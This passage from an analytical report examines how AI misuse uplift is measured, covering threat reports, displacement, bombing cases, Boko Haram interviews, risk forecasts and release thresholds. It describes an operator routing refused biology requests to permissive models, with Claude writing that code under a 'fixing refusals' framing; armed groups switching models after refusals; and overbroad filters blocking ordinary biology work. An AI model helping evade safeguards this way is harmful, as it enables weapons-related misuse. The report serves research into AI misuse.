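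Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm a person caused with AI than they would have without it, and assesses it by looking at the speed, scale and depth of the operation. But a case report has no comparison group, so its assessment of uplift is an investigator's opinion. The company's interests could bias that opinion in either direction, because reporting little uplift makes the company look responsible, while reporting a dramatic case makes its model look capable.

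Careful users are also less likely to appear in the records. Anthropic warns that sophisticated people can disguise dangerous biological work as ordinary research, and that users who openly state a harmful aim are often unsophisticated. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that GTG-1002, a group of Chinese state hackers, would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built a private one. She suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. If she is right, its behavior is a poor guide to how hackers act when they want to stay hidden.

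A developer can't see everything that happens on its own service, because some customers have agreements that the company won't keep their conversations. The platform behind the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer.

Developers also can't track most operations once the user takes the results elsewhere. For influence operations, Anthropic checks public sources and rates each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but the campaign only reached Category Two because most of the articles attracted little observable attention. The radio propaganda in the Central African Republic was a much simpler operation, but it reached Category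 Four because a real station broadcast it every day. Ranking the two by how much the model wrote would have wrongly placed the French campaign higher. The Breakout Scale measures only reach, and doesn't show whether anybody believed the content.

### When a refused user goes elsewhere

The chikungunya case is the clearest public example of displacement, in which a safeguard moves misuse to another service instead of stopping it. The user reached Claude through an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had noticed that Claude's refusals annoyed customers, so he built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

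Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and its partners helped take down the networks that the platform used. The operator returned within days. He later changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions directly to more permissive models, and ran a test that failed if any of these questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because he had described the task as fixing excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

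The formula N × a × (p1 − p0) leaves out displacement. If some refused users get help elsewhere, it becomes:

added successful attacks = N × [a × (p1 − p0) + (1 − a) × q × (p2 − p0)]

Here q is the chance that a refused user gets help from another model, and p2 is the chance of success with that help. The first part is the harm done through the original model, and the second is the harm done through another model after a refusal.

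Take 1,000 attempts on Model B from the earlier example, which helps 5% of users and raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points. Suppose that 80% of the refused users get help from another model:

| Gain in the chance of success from the other model (p2 − p0) | Attacks added through Model B | Attacks added through the other model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | 15 | 25 |
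| 15 points | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| 20 points | 10 | 152 | 162 |

Without safeguards, Model B would add 200 successful attacks, so the company might think its safeguards prevented 190 of them. If the other model is nearly as good and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points, the safeguards prevented only 76, because the other 114 attacks still happened with that model's help. The company's records would look the same in all three rows.

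Safeguards can still prevent a lot of harm when the alternatives are much weaker. Anthropic's filters had this effect on the bird flu researcher, who had to use older Claude models. How long the benefit lasts depends on how quickly permissive models improve.

Nobody knows a realistic value for q. One determined operator is poor evidence about the average refused user, who may give up. But using several models seems fairly common among the people developers catch. The dating apps used models from several companies, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Some do this because the models have different strengths, so using several isn't always displacement.

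### Making the records measurable

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. Without a total to compare it with, that number can't show whether misuse is becoming more common. If the number of networks doubled while the number of users quadrupled, the rate of misuse would halve. Companies could publish how many accounts were active, how many they investigated and how many they banned for each type of misuse.

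They would also have to say whether they counted accounts or people. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while a single account in the orthopoxvirus case served more than a dozen customers.

Red teaming could help estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Suppose testers secretly open 100 accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse, and the company's normal monitoring catches 60 of them. If it catches 300 real misuse accounts over the same period, the true number of such accounts would be about 300 / 0.6 = 500. The estimate assumes that real misusers are as easy to catch as the testers. The most careful ones probably aren't, so 500 would be too low.

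Companies also need common definitions before their findings can be compared. OpenAI described the effects of misuse in terms of new capabilities, Google in terms of productivity, and Anthropic in terms of speed, scale and depth. For cyberattacks, companies could start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that Guru and colleagues used to classify the 832 accounts they studied. They found that ATT&CK has no category for an AI model that runs several stages of an attack by itself, which was the most distinctive feature of GTG-1002.

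Outside experts need access to more than the finished report. A reviewer who sees only the published cases can object to exaggerated wording, but can't tell whether the company left out a more serious case or one that made its product look bad. Independent auditors could examine a random sample of investigations under a confidentiality agreement and judge the uplift themselves. The records contain private conversations, including those of innocent users, so a company has reason to limit who sees them.

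The largest gap is information about victims. Researchers could ask a sample of the 25,000 people on the dating apps how much they spent, and compare them with users of similar apps where people write the messages. For network attacks, they could record what the intruders took, how long they went unnoticed and how much the recovery cost. Google has an advantage because its reports draw partly on the work of Mandiant, its business that helps organisations after an attack. Investigators who start with a victim can find attacks that used any company's model or none, but they may not be able to tell which, since a stolen password looks the same whether a person or an AI used it.

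## Evidence from armed groups and bombing investigations

Police investigating a bombing also start with the victims, and they sometimes recover the attacker's phone or laptop with his chatbot conversations on it. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build bombs, so most public evidence about how attackers use AI with conventional weapons comes from seized devices, court documents and interviews. These sources can show that someone consulted a chatbot, but it is much harder to show that the attack would have failed or done less damage without one.

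### Judging cause after an attack

A trial compares groups, while an investigator has a single event to explain. The two are related, though. Suppose that people like the attacker succeed with probability p1 if they use AI and p0 if they don't, and that AI never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked. Among the successful attacks by people who used AI, the share that would have failed without it is:

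(p1 − p0) / p1

If 5% of attackers succeed with AI and 4% would succeed without it, AI accounts for 20% of the successes, so four in five of the successful attackers would have succeeded anyway. If only 1% would succeed without AI, it accounts for 80%. Nobody knows these probabilities for bombings, so investigators have to look for clues in the details of each case.

To judge whether a chatbot helped an attacker, investigators can begin with a timeline of his purchases, journeys, tests and conversations. The chatbot can't have helped with anything he did before he used it. Investigators can also ask what he already knew from his job, his training or other people, and whether people with a similar background carried out similar attacks before chatbots existed. The most convincing evidence would be a step he kept failing at until he discussed it with the chatbot and succeeded using the solution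 it suggested. Even this wouldn't prove that he needed the chatbot, because he might have been about to solve the problem himself.

Investigators also need a baseline for how easily the attacker could have found the same information without the chatbot. They could give the attacker's questions to people who have only a search engine, and record how many find good answers and how long they take. Showing that the chatbot's answers were already public isn't enough, because information that exists online may still be hard to find.

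### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, had shot himself inside it just before. Fortune (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and that the hotel had almost no damage.

Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT. He had looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). He also searched for the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Michigan Public, 2025). Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had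 helped someone "build a particular device".

The searches are good evidence of what Livelsberger wanted to know, but they don't justify the word "game-changer". A shop or a state website could have answered several of the questions. The question about quantity relates more closely to the device and suggests that he either lacked some knowledge or wanted to check it. But a Special Forces soldier probably knew more about explosives than most people, and none of the questions police listed shows ChatGPT solving a problem that had stopped him.

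The limited damage doesn't prove that ChatGPT's help was poor, either. McMahill thought that Livelsberger had probably planned a more destructive attack, but that the vehicle's steel sides had absorbed much of the force.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died, and the US Justice Department says the explosion injured numerous people and destroyed the clinic's building. In June, prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying chemicals for the explosives. The two men had met in online forums through their shared belief that people should not have children, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility clinic* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

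Fox News reports that Park allegedly used an AI chatbot to search for information, while other accounts say Bartkus did. This matters because the two men may have had different knowledge beforehand.

Prosecutors alleged that Park began buying and shipping the chemicals in October 2022, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. If the allegation is right, a chatbot is very unlikely to explain why the men started. The men could also learn from each other. Fox News quotes a prosecutor saying that Park spent about two weeks at Bartkus's home in early 2025, where they ran experiments in the garage.

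A chatbot might still have helped them at a later stage. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the conversations' dates and contents with the experiments' results. Park died in custody a few weeks after prosecutors charged him, so no jury will decide whether the allegations were true.

Attackers used vehicle bombs for decades before chatbots existed, so the type of weapon in these two cases does not suggest that AI was necessary. These particular men might still have been less effective without it.

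### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria, where the jihadist movement Boko Haram has fought the government for 17 years. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *God has helped us, and so will AI* on July 10, 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she based it on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

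Researchers had previously relied mostly on extremists' online activity. The German broadcaster DW, for example, describes an analysis of messaging channels where extremists shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Such channels are a good source on propaganda but reveal much less about what fighters do in their camps.

The former members told Juelich that both main factions of Boko Haram had used AI for much more than propaganda. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the factions had asked for help identifying captured weapons, designing explosive devices, planning attacks, avoiding surveillance and reviewing afterwards what had gone wrong.

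Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions to commanders or specialist units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* says these units had five to 20 people. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had trained selected commanders and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. One training session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. When a model refused a request, the units might try another model, switch accounts or ask the trainers for help.

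A group organised this way is a very different adversary from the lone users in most safety tests. One member can learn how to get answers from a model and then do it for hundreds of fighters, so the average member's skill hardly matters.

### Whether AI made Boko Haram more effective

According to HSToday, Juelich neither estimates how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor says that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Premium Times reviewed her 93-page report and wrote in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the report contains no forensic evidence or company records linking the group to the AI systems. Juelich acknowledged that she could not independently corroborate several claims, because the group is secretive and active members are hard to reach.

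The interviews are still fairly strong evidence that the group used AI. Members of rival factions described similar practices, and they said that they had learned them from different outside contacts. But people can agree that a tool was useful and all be wrong about how much it changed. The improvements that they described also have other possible explanations:

| Reported improvement | Reported role of AI | Another possible explanation |
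|---|---|---|
| Smaller, better-coordinated raids | Advice on how many fighters to send | Commanders learned from heavy losses |
| Crossing defensive trenches on motorcycles | Instruction in how to jump them | Riders learned from practice or videos |
| More powerful explosives | Advice on design | Foreign operatives shared their experience |
| Armed drones | Help with learning to adapt them | Other jihadist groups already had the skill |

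The first row comes from a former fighter who said that his group once sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. That may be true, but losing almost a third of the force would have given a commander good reason to reconsider even without AI.

Crossing the trenches comes closest to a step that failed until the group used AI. ADF Magazine reports that trenches around military bases had stymied the group's attacks before commanders asked AI for a way across. This sequence is better evidence than a general statement that AI helped, but an investigator would still want to know how many attempts had failed before, what else changed at the same time, and whether groups without AI crossed similar trenches.

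For drones, the comparison with groups that didn't have AI weakens the case. Islamic State was already dropping explosives from small drones in Iraq by 2017, years before ChatGPT. Juelich herself concludes that knowledge of AI spreads through the same networks that have long spread knowledge of weapons and drones. A trainer who brings AI on a laptop may also have years of combat experience, and the fighters may find it hard to tell which of the two helped them.

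The choice of interviewees could also make AI look more reliable than it was. A former commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" while AI "gives you accuracy", according to Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of her article. But Juelich could not have interviewed anyone who died after following bad advice about explosives. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models often gave novices plausible but wrong answers, and there is no obvious reason why fighters would not have received such answers in 2024.

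Because the trainers taught only selected commanders, a researcher with reliable records of attacks may be able to get better evidence by comparing how units changed after their commanders gained access to AI with how other units changed over the same period. Suppose that the share of successful raids rose from 30% to 45% in units with access and from 30% to 40% in units without it. The estimated effect of AI would be 5 percentage points, not 15, because the units without access also improved by 10 points. This estimate would be too high if the faction had trained its most promising commanders first or if the trainers had also taught them other skills, and too low if the other units had been sending their questions to the AI specialists.

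### Small improvements to many attacks

ASIS International treats the interviews as a sign of uplift. It quotes the report's claim that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have made possible. This claim is stronger than the study's evidence can support, because the study measured neither the separate improvements nor their combined effect.

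Other researchers expect AI to have a less dramatic effect. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, and thinks it is less likely to lead to new types of attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich agrees that the known cases have not reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear, but she finds this less reassuring than they do because she thinks small gains can add up to new capabilities.

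A small gain in success rate matters more to an armed group than to a lone attacker because the group attacks more often. If a group carries out 200 raids a year and AI raises its success rate from 30% to 33%, it has six more successful raids a year. It would take 200 lone attackers, each trying once, to add six successes from the same gain, and that many lone attackers are much rarer than an insurgency that carries out 200 raids.

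It is also unclear how well the group's methods would work on current models. ASIS International says most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, and that AI companies told The New York Times their safeguards had improved significantly since then. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), by ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, overstates the study's findings in saying they show how easily terrorists can bypass "all guardrails". The interviews suggest trained users often got answers, but the study did not test the latest safeguards.

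The companies' assurances deserve some doubt as well. According to Juelich's article, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when the office's investigators prompted them. This red-team result is evidence that safeguards can still fail, but not that the plans were better than what an experienced insurgent could write.

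### The plots that nobody sees

ICCT has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes the arrest of a teenager in Montreal, who police say may have used AI to plan a school attack. Cases like these can show what plotters ask AI for and at which stage. But researchers can learn almost nothing about whether AI made the plots more likely to succeed by counting them.

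Suppose that 200 people plan an attack and 20 succeed, ten with a chatbot and ten without. Investigators who study only the successful attacks will find that half involved AI. That finding is compatible with all of these possibilities:

| | Planned with a chatbot | Planned without one | Success rate with | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes no difference | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
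| The chatbot helps | 40 | 160 | 25% | 6% |
| The chatbot hinders | 160 | 40 | 6% | 25% |

To tell them apart, investigators would need to know about the 180 people who failed or gave up. Police do find some of them, as the Montreal arrest may illustrate. But someone who quietly abandons a plan leaves no crime scene, and he may have abandoned it because a chatbot refused to help or gave him advice that didn't work. So the cases where AI helped an attacker least are among the least likely to become public. AI developers may have records of some of these cases, but only those their monitoring detects.

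Chatbot use can also affect who gets caught. A plotter who types his intentions into a monitored service may attract attention that he would not attract by reading a library book. AI users would then be overrepresented among known plotters, even if AI made no attack more likely to succeed. And as chatbots become more common, more attackers will have used one for something, whether or not it helped with the attack.

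Police could reduce some of these biases by checking for chatbot use in every serious plot, including foiled ones, and recording when it began and what the person tried next. Researchers could then compare how far plotters got with and without AI. Plotters who chose to use AI might still differ from the others in skill or determination, so the comparison would work best among people with similar training and plans.

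## From test results to risk estimates and release decisions

Before a company releases a model, it has to estimate the harm from the tests it has run, because investigators can learn how attackers use the model only after its release. To make that estimate, someone must judge how much a laboratory or benchmark result should change the estimated chance of a real attack.

### From a laboratory result to the chance of an outbreak

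The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to make this judgement about the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, explain that 30 of them were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Before the results were available, they predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks:

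| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about laboratory work made the worst predictions, although with only 17 virologists this may be partly chance.

The respondents also estimated the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Both attacks and accidental laboratory releases counted. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

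Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the outbreak risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 25% of novices succeeded with the models and 5% without them. The median estimate was 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%.

### Why risk rises less than uplift

A fivefold uplift therefore little more than doubled the estimated risk. The other obstacles to an attack can't explain this difference by themselves. If a model makes a novice five times as likely to complete one step and leaves the later steps unchanged, the novice's overall chance of success still rises fivefold, however small it is.

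A better explanation is that much of the risk has nothing to do with novices. A laboratory accident, a government programme or a trained biologist could also cause an outbreak. Suppose that a share *f* of the risk comes from people whose chance of success rises in line with the trial result, and that the rest of the risk stays the same. An uplift of *k* then multiplies the total risk by:

1 + f × (k − 1)

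If *f* is one third, a fivefold uplift multiplies the risk by 2.33, raising it from 0.3% to 0.7%. A tenfold uplift multiplies it by 4, raising it to 1.2%, close to the respondents' 1.3%. Their answers fit the view that about a third of the risk depends on novices' skill, but they may have reasoned differently. Some may have doubted that a trial result would carry over to real attacks, or expected safeguards to stop some users.

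Skill also leads to misuse only if someone wants to use it that way. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This reassuringly suggests that few people want to carry out such attacks, but it is less reassuring about what would happen if those few gained skills they now lack.

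A model could also raise the risk more than a laboratory trial suggests if it helps attackers use a weapon as well as make one. Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas but released it ineffectively. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood than the laboratory work.

### How much the forecasts are worth

These estimates are weak evidence about the size of the risk because nobody can check them. If no large human-caused outbreak happens in 2028, that will fit estimates of 0.3% and 3% almost equally well.

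The respondents also disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is small by comparison. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median that fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. But someone who is good at predicting a trial isn't necessarily good at predicting outbreaks.

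Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median respondent at first expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When the researchers told people to assume a success rate of 25%, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. This may be because the hypothetical trial had a lower success rate without models, so the uplift was greater. Asking about increasingly high success rates may also encourage people to give higher answers.

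The range of estimates was much narrower in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues interpret as greater consensus. But by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about outbreaks.

The survey is most convincing where the researchers could compare the answers with a known result. Most respondents overestimated how much 2025 models would help novices, so expert opinion about uplift will probably be wrong fairly often when it is used in place of a trial.

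### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Instead of asking for one overall probability, researchers can split a risk into parts and estimate each separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For each, they calculated:

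expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of their scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals break in, steal and lock the company's data, and demand money. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
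| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $158 million |

The expected damage more than triples, even though no single input more than doubles. Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every stage in their model, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages and a 55% chance at each, the overall chance is 5%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the overall chance rises to nearly 8%.

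The researchers began with a baseline that excludes any significant help from AI, drawn from incident records, case studies, and reports by government agencies and security companies. One expert reviewed each scenario. The researchers represented an AI model's hacking ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They then asked how a model that could complete tasks of a given difficulty would change each input in the formula. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, discussed their disagreements, and answered again. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

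Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each input from the estimators' ranges and multiplied the values together. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

The inputs differ greatly in how much evidence supports them:

| Input | Basis | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and damage without AI | Past incidents, adjusted by experts | Partly |
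| The AI model's hacking ability | Benchmark scores | Yes |
| Effect of that ability on real attacks | Opinions of experts and language models | No |
| Attackers' access to the AI model | Assumed to be complete | No |

The third row contains the uplift, so the most important part of the calculation is a guess. The benchmarks are also a poor match for some inputs. Neither tests how well a model deceives people, although several of the scenarios involve phishing.

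Errors in the inputs multiply as well. If each of the four is 50% too high, the result is about five times too high. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain, but nobody knows whether they were more accurate.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This isn't surprising, because they included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

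The method is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two experts who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" may find they agree on the chance of success and differ only on how many new groups will start attacking. Researchers can then look for evidence on that question. A single overall probability, like the one in the outbreak survey, doesn't show where experts disagree.

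### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5

Companies rarely base release decisions on such a calculation. They usually judge whether a new model has reached certain capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives an unusually detailed account of such a judgement. These are versions of the same model. Fable 5 is available to the public, with filters that restrict what it can do in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

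Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team would then no longer need to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists.

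Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it found this difficult to say with full confidence. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but was close. These were some of the main tests:

| Test | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three with one |
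| Catastrophic biological scenarios | Five teams of three | Participants reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agents | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model alone | 56%, compared with 22% for experts |
| Predicting the properties of RNA sequences | The model alone | Above the 90th percentile of human participants |

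Anthropic considered the crop exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have reached CB-2. It suggested that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise couldn't show whether specialists would have had an advantage without it. With so few teams, the best two would both lack a specialist one time in five by chance if specialist knowledge made no difference. The graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours in the exercise, but nobody tried it without AI.

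Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor strategic judgement. For example, it sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results in short tests, because in its experience models do less well at real work. These arguments are reasonable but leave a lot to the company's judgement. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

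Despite this decision, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be right because the CB-2 threshold is about replacing a specialist, and a model can also help a team that already has one. Suppose that an expert team has a 10% chance of developing a new weapon, and a model raises this to 20% but can't replace the team's specialist. The model hasn't reached the threshold, so a company that checked only the threshold would miss that the danger from this team had doubled.

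Anthropic also considered safeguards and security. It added new filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research and pass such requests to a weaker model. It admitted that a highly capable government that made a determined attempt might have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing it. Overall, it concluded that the catastrophic risk from new weapons was "low, but higher than for any previous model". It didn't give a number for "low", so readers can't tell whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

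Three months later, Anthropic again placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises another problem with the RNA test. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was limited to a million tokens, costing about $50. If more tokens would have improved the model's score, the test understated what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

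### Acting before the evidence is clear

Anthropic took a precautionary approach to CB-1 and would have treated Mythos 5 as below the threshold only with compelling evidence that it was. OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's threshold concerned meaningful help to novices, and the company said it didn't have definitive evidence that the agent could provide this.

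Precaution makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. Suppose a set of filters costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. The filters are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A small trial with no significant result is unlikely to bring that probability below 1%.

Anthropic was less strict about CB-2. If it had required compelling evidence that Mythos 5 was below that threshold too, it would probably have treated a model "near the border" as having reached it. The practical difference may have been small, since Anthropic added safeguards for advanced biology anyway.

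Overly broad safeguards also harm legitimate users. Anthropic put wide coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and the filters blocked many ordinary biology questions. Some researchers and students lost access to help that posed no danger until an update in August, which cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times.

Precaution can also reduce what outsiders learn. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has safeguards that keep the risk low. This saves effort, but people then know less about how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed or somebody stole it.

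### Trials that finish after the decision

Better trials would reduce the need for guesswork, but they take too long for most release decisions. Righetti, who worked on the novice trial with Active Site, described the problem in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

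Righetti thinks finding skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money. He estimates the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so the trial wasn't unusually expensive. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but much of that advantage disappears once models outscore experts.

He proposes running large trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year, separately from any particular release. Companies would continue to run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people could do. If a trial revealed more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on models it had already released.

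This plan only works if the company can still change how people use the model. It can add filters to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Righetti accepts this limit and adds that the plan would also fail if a few months of extra risk were intolerable. He wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they're needed, because good filters can take months to build.

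Regular trials would also have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. Righetti says that most of the cost is fixed, so it might not triple, but the extra participants would need laboratory space and supervision.

### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

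Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict the uplift from models that nobody has tested on people. They propose a regression, a formula that relates one quantity to several others:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the β values from models that had already been through a trial. On the day a new model finished training, they could use its benchmark scores to predict its uplift, and run a new trial only if the prediction was high enough to cause concern.

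The proposal needs far more trials than exist. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, and only five have a value for U. All five concern biology, but some participants wrote attack plans while others answered research questions, so the ratios don't measure the same thing. With five results and five benchmarks, the formula could usually fit every result exactly, even if the results were random.

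Predictions based on a few uncertain trials can also vary widely. If a model scoring 40 on a benchmark gave an uplift of 1.2 in a trial and a model scoring 50 gave 1.6, a straight line through these points would predict 2.4 for a model scoring 70. If the second result were 1.3 instead, the prediction would be 1.5. Chance could easily shift a result by more than this 0.3 difference, since the confidence interval for U in the novice trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

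Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, as Righetti notes, so it would be hard to tell from a regression which of them matter. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its score stops rising even if uplift keeps rising.

A trial that compared several models could supply more than one result for the regression, but only if each participant used a single model. In the novice trial, people could switch between models freely, so it produced one estimate for all the models together. Dividing the participants among five models would give five estimates, each from a much smaller group. Until there are more trials, the choice is between a regression with too little data and expert opinion of the kind Murray and colleagues collected.

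### What the UK's new laboratory will test

Governments could pay for regular trials. In October 2026, the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money ($134 million; Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). That would pay for about 70 trials at the price of Active Site's trial. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as free use of their models.

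The Lab doesn't appear to have plans for such trials. The government's description, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces, says the Lab will initially aim to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It doesn't mention uplift trials or tests of AI models. Hindustan Times reports that the Lab will also try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but doesn't explain how. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says further details of the Lab's remit have yet to emerge.

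The Lab's work could still reduce harm, because earlier detection and faster treatment would make an outbreak less damaging whether or not AI helped cause it. The AI Security Institute is still responsible for testing models and is to receive another £120 million. It has already commissioned one randomised trial, RAND's study of cyberattacks, so it has some experience of the work Righetti wants done twice a year.
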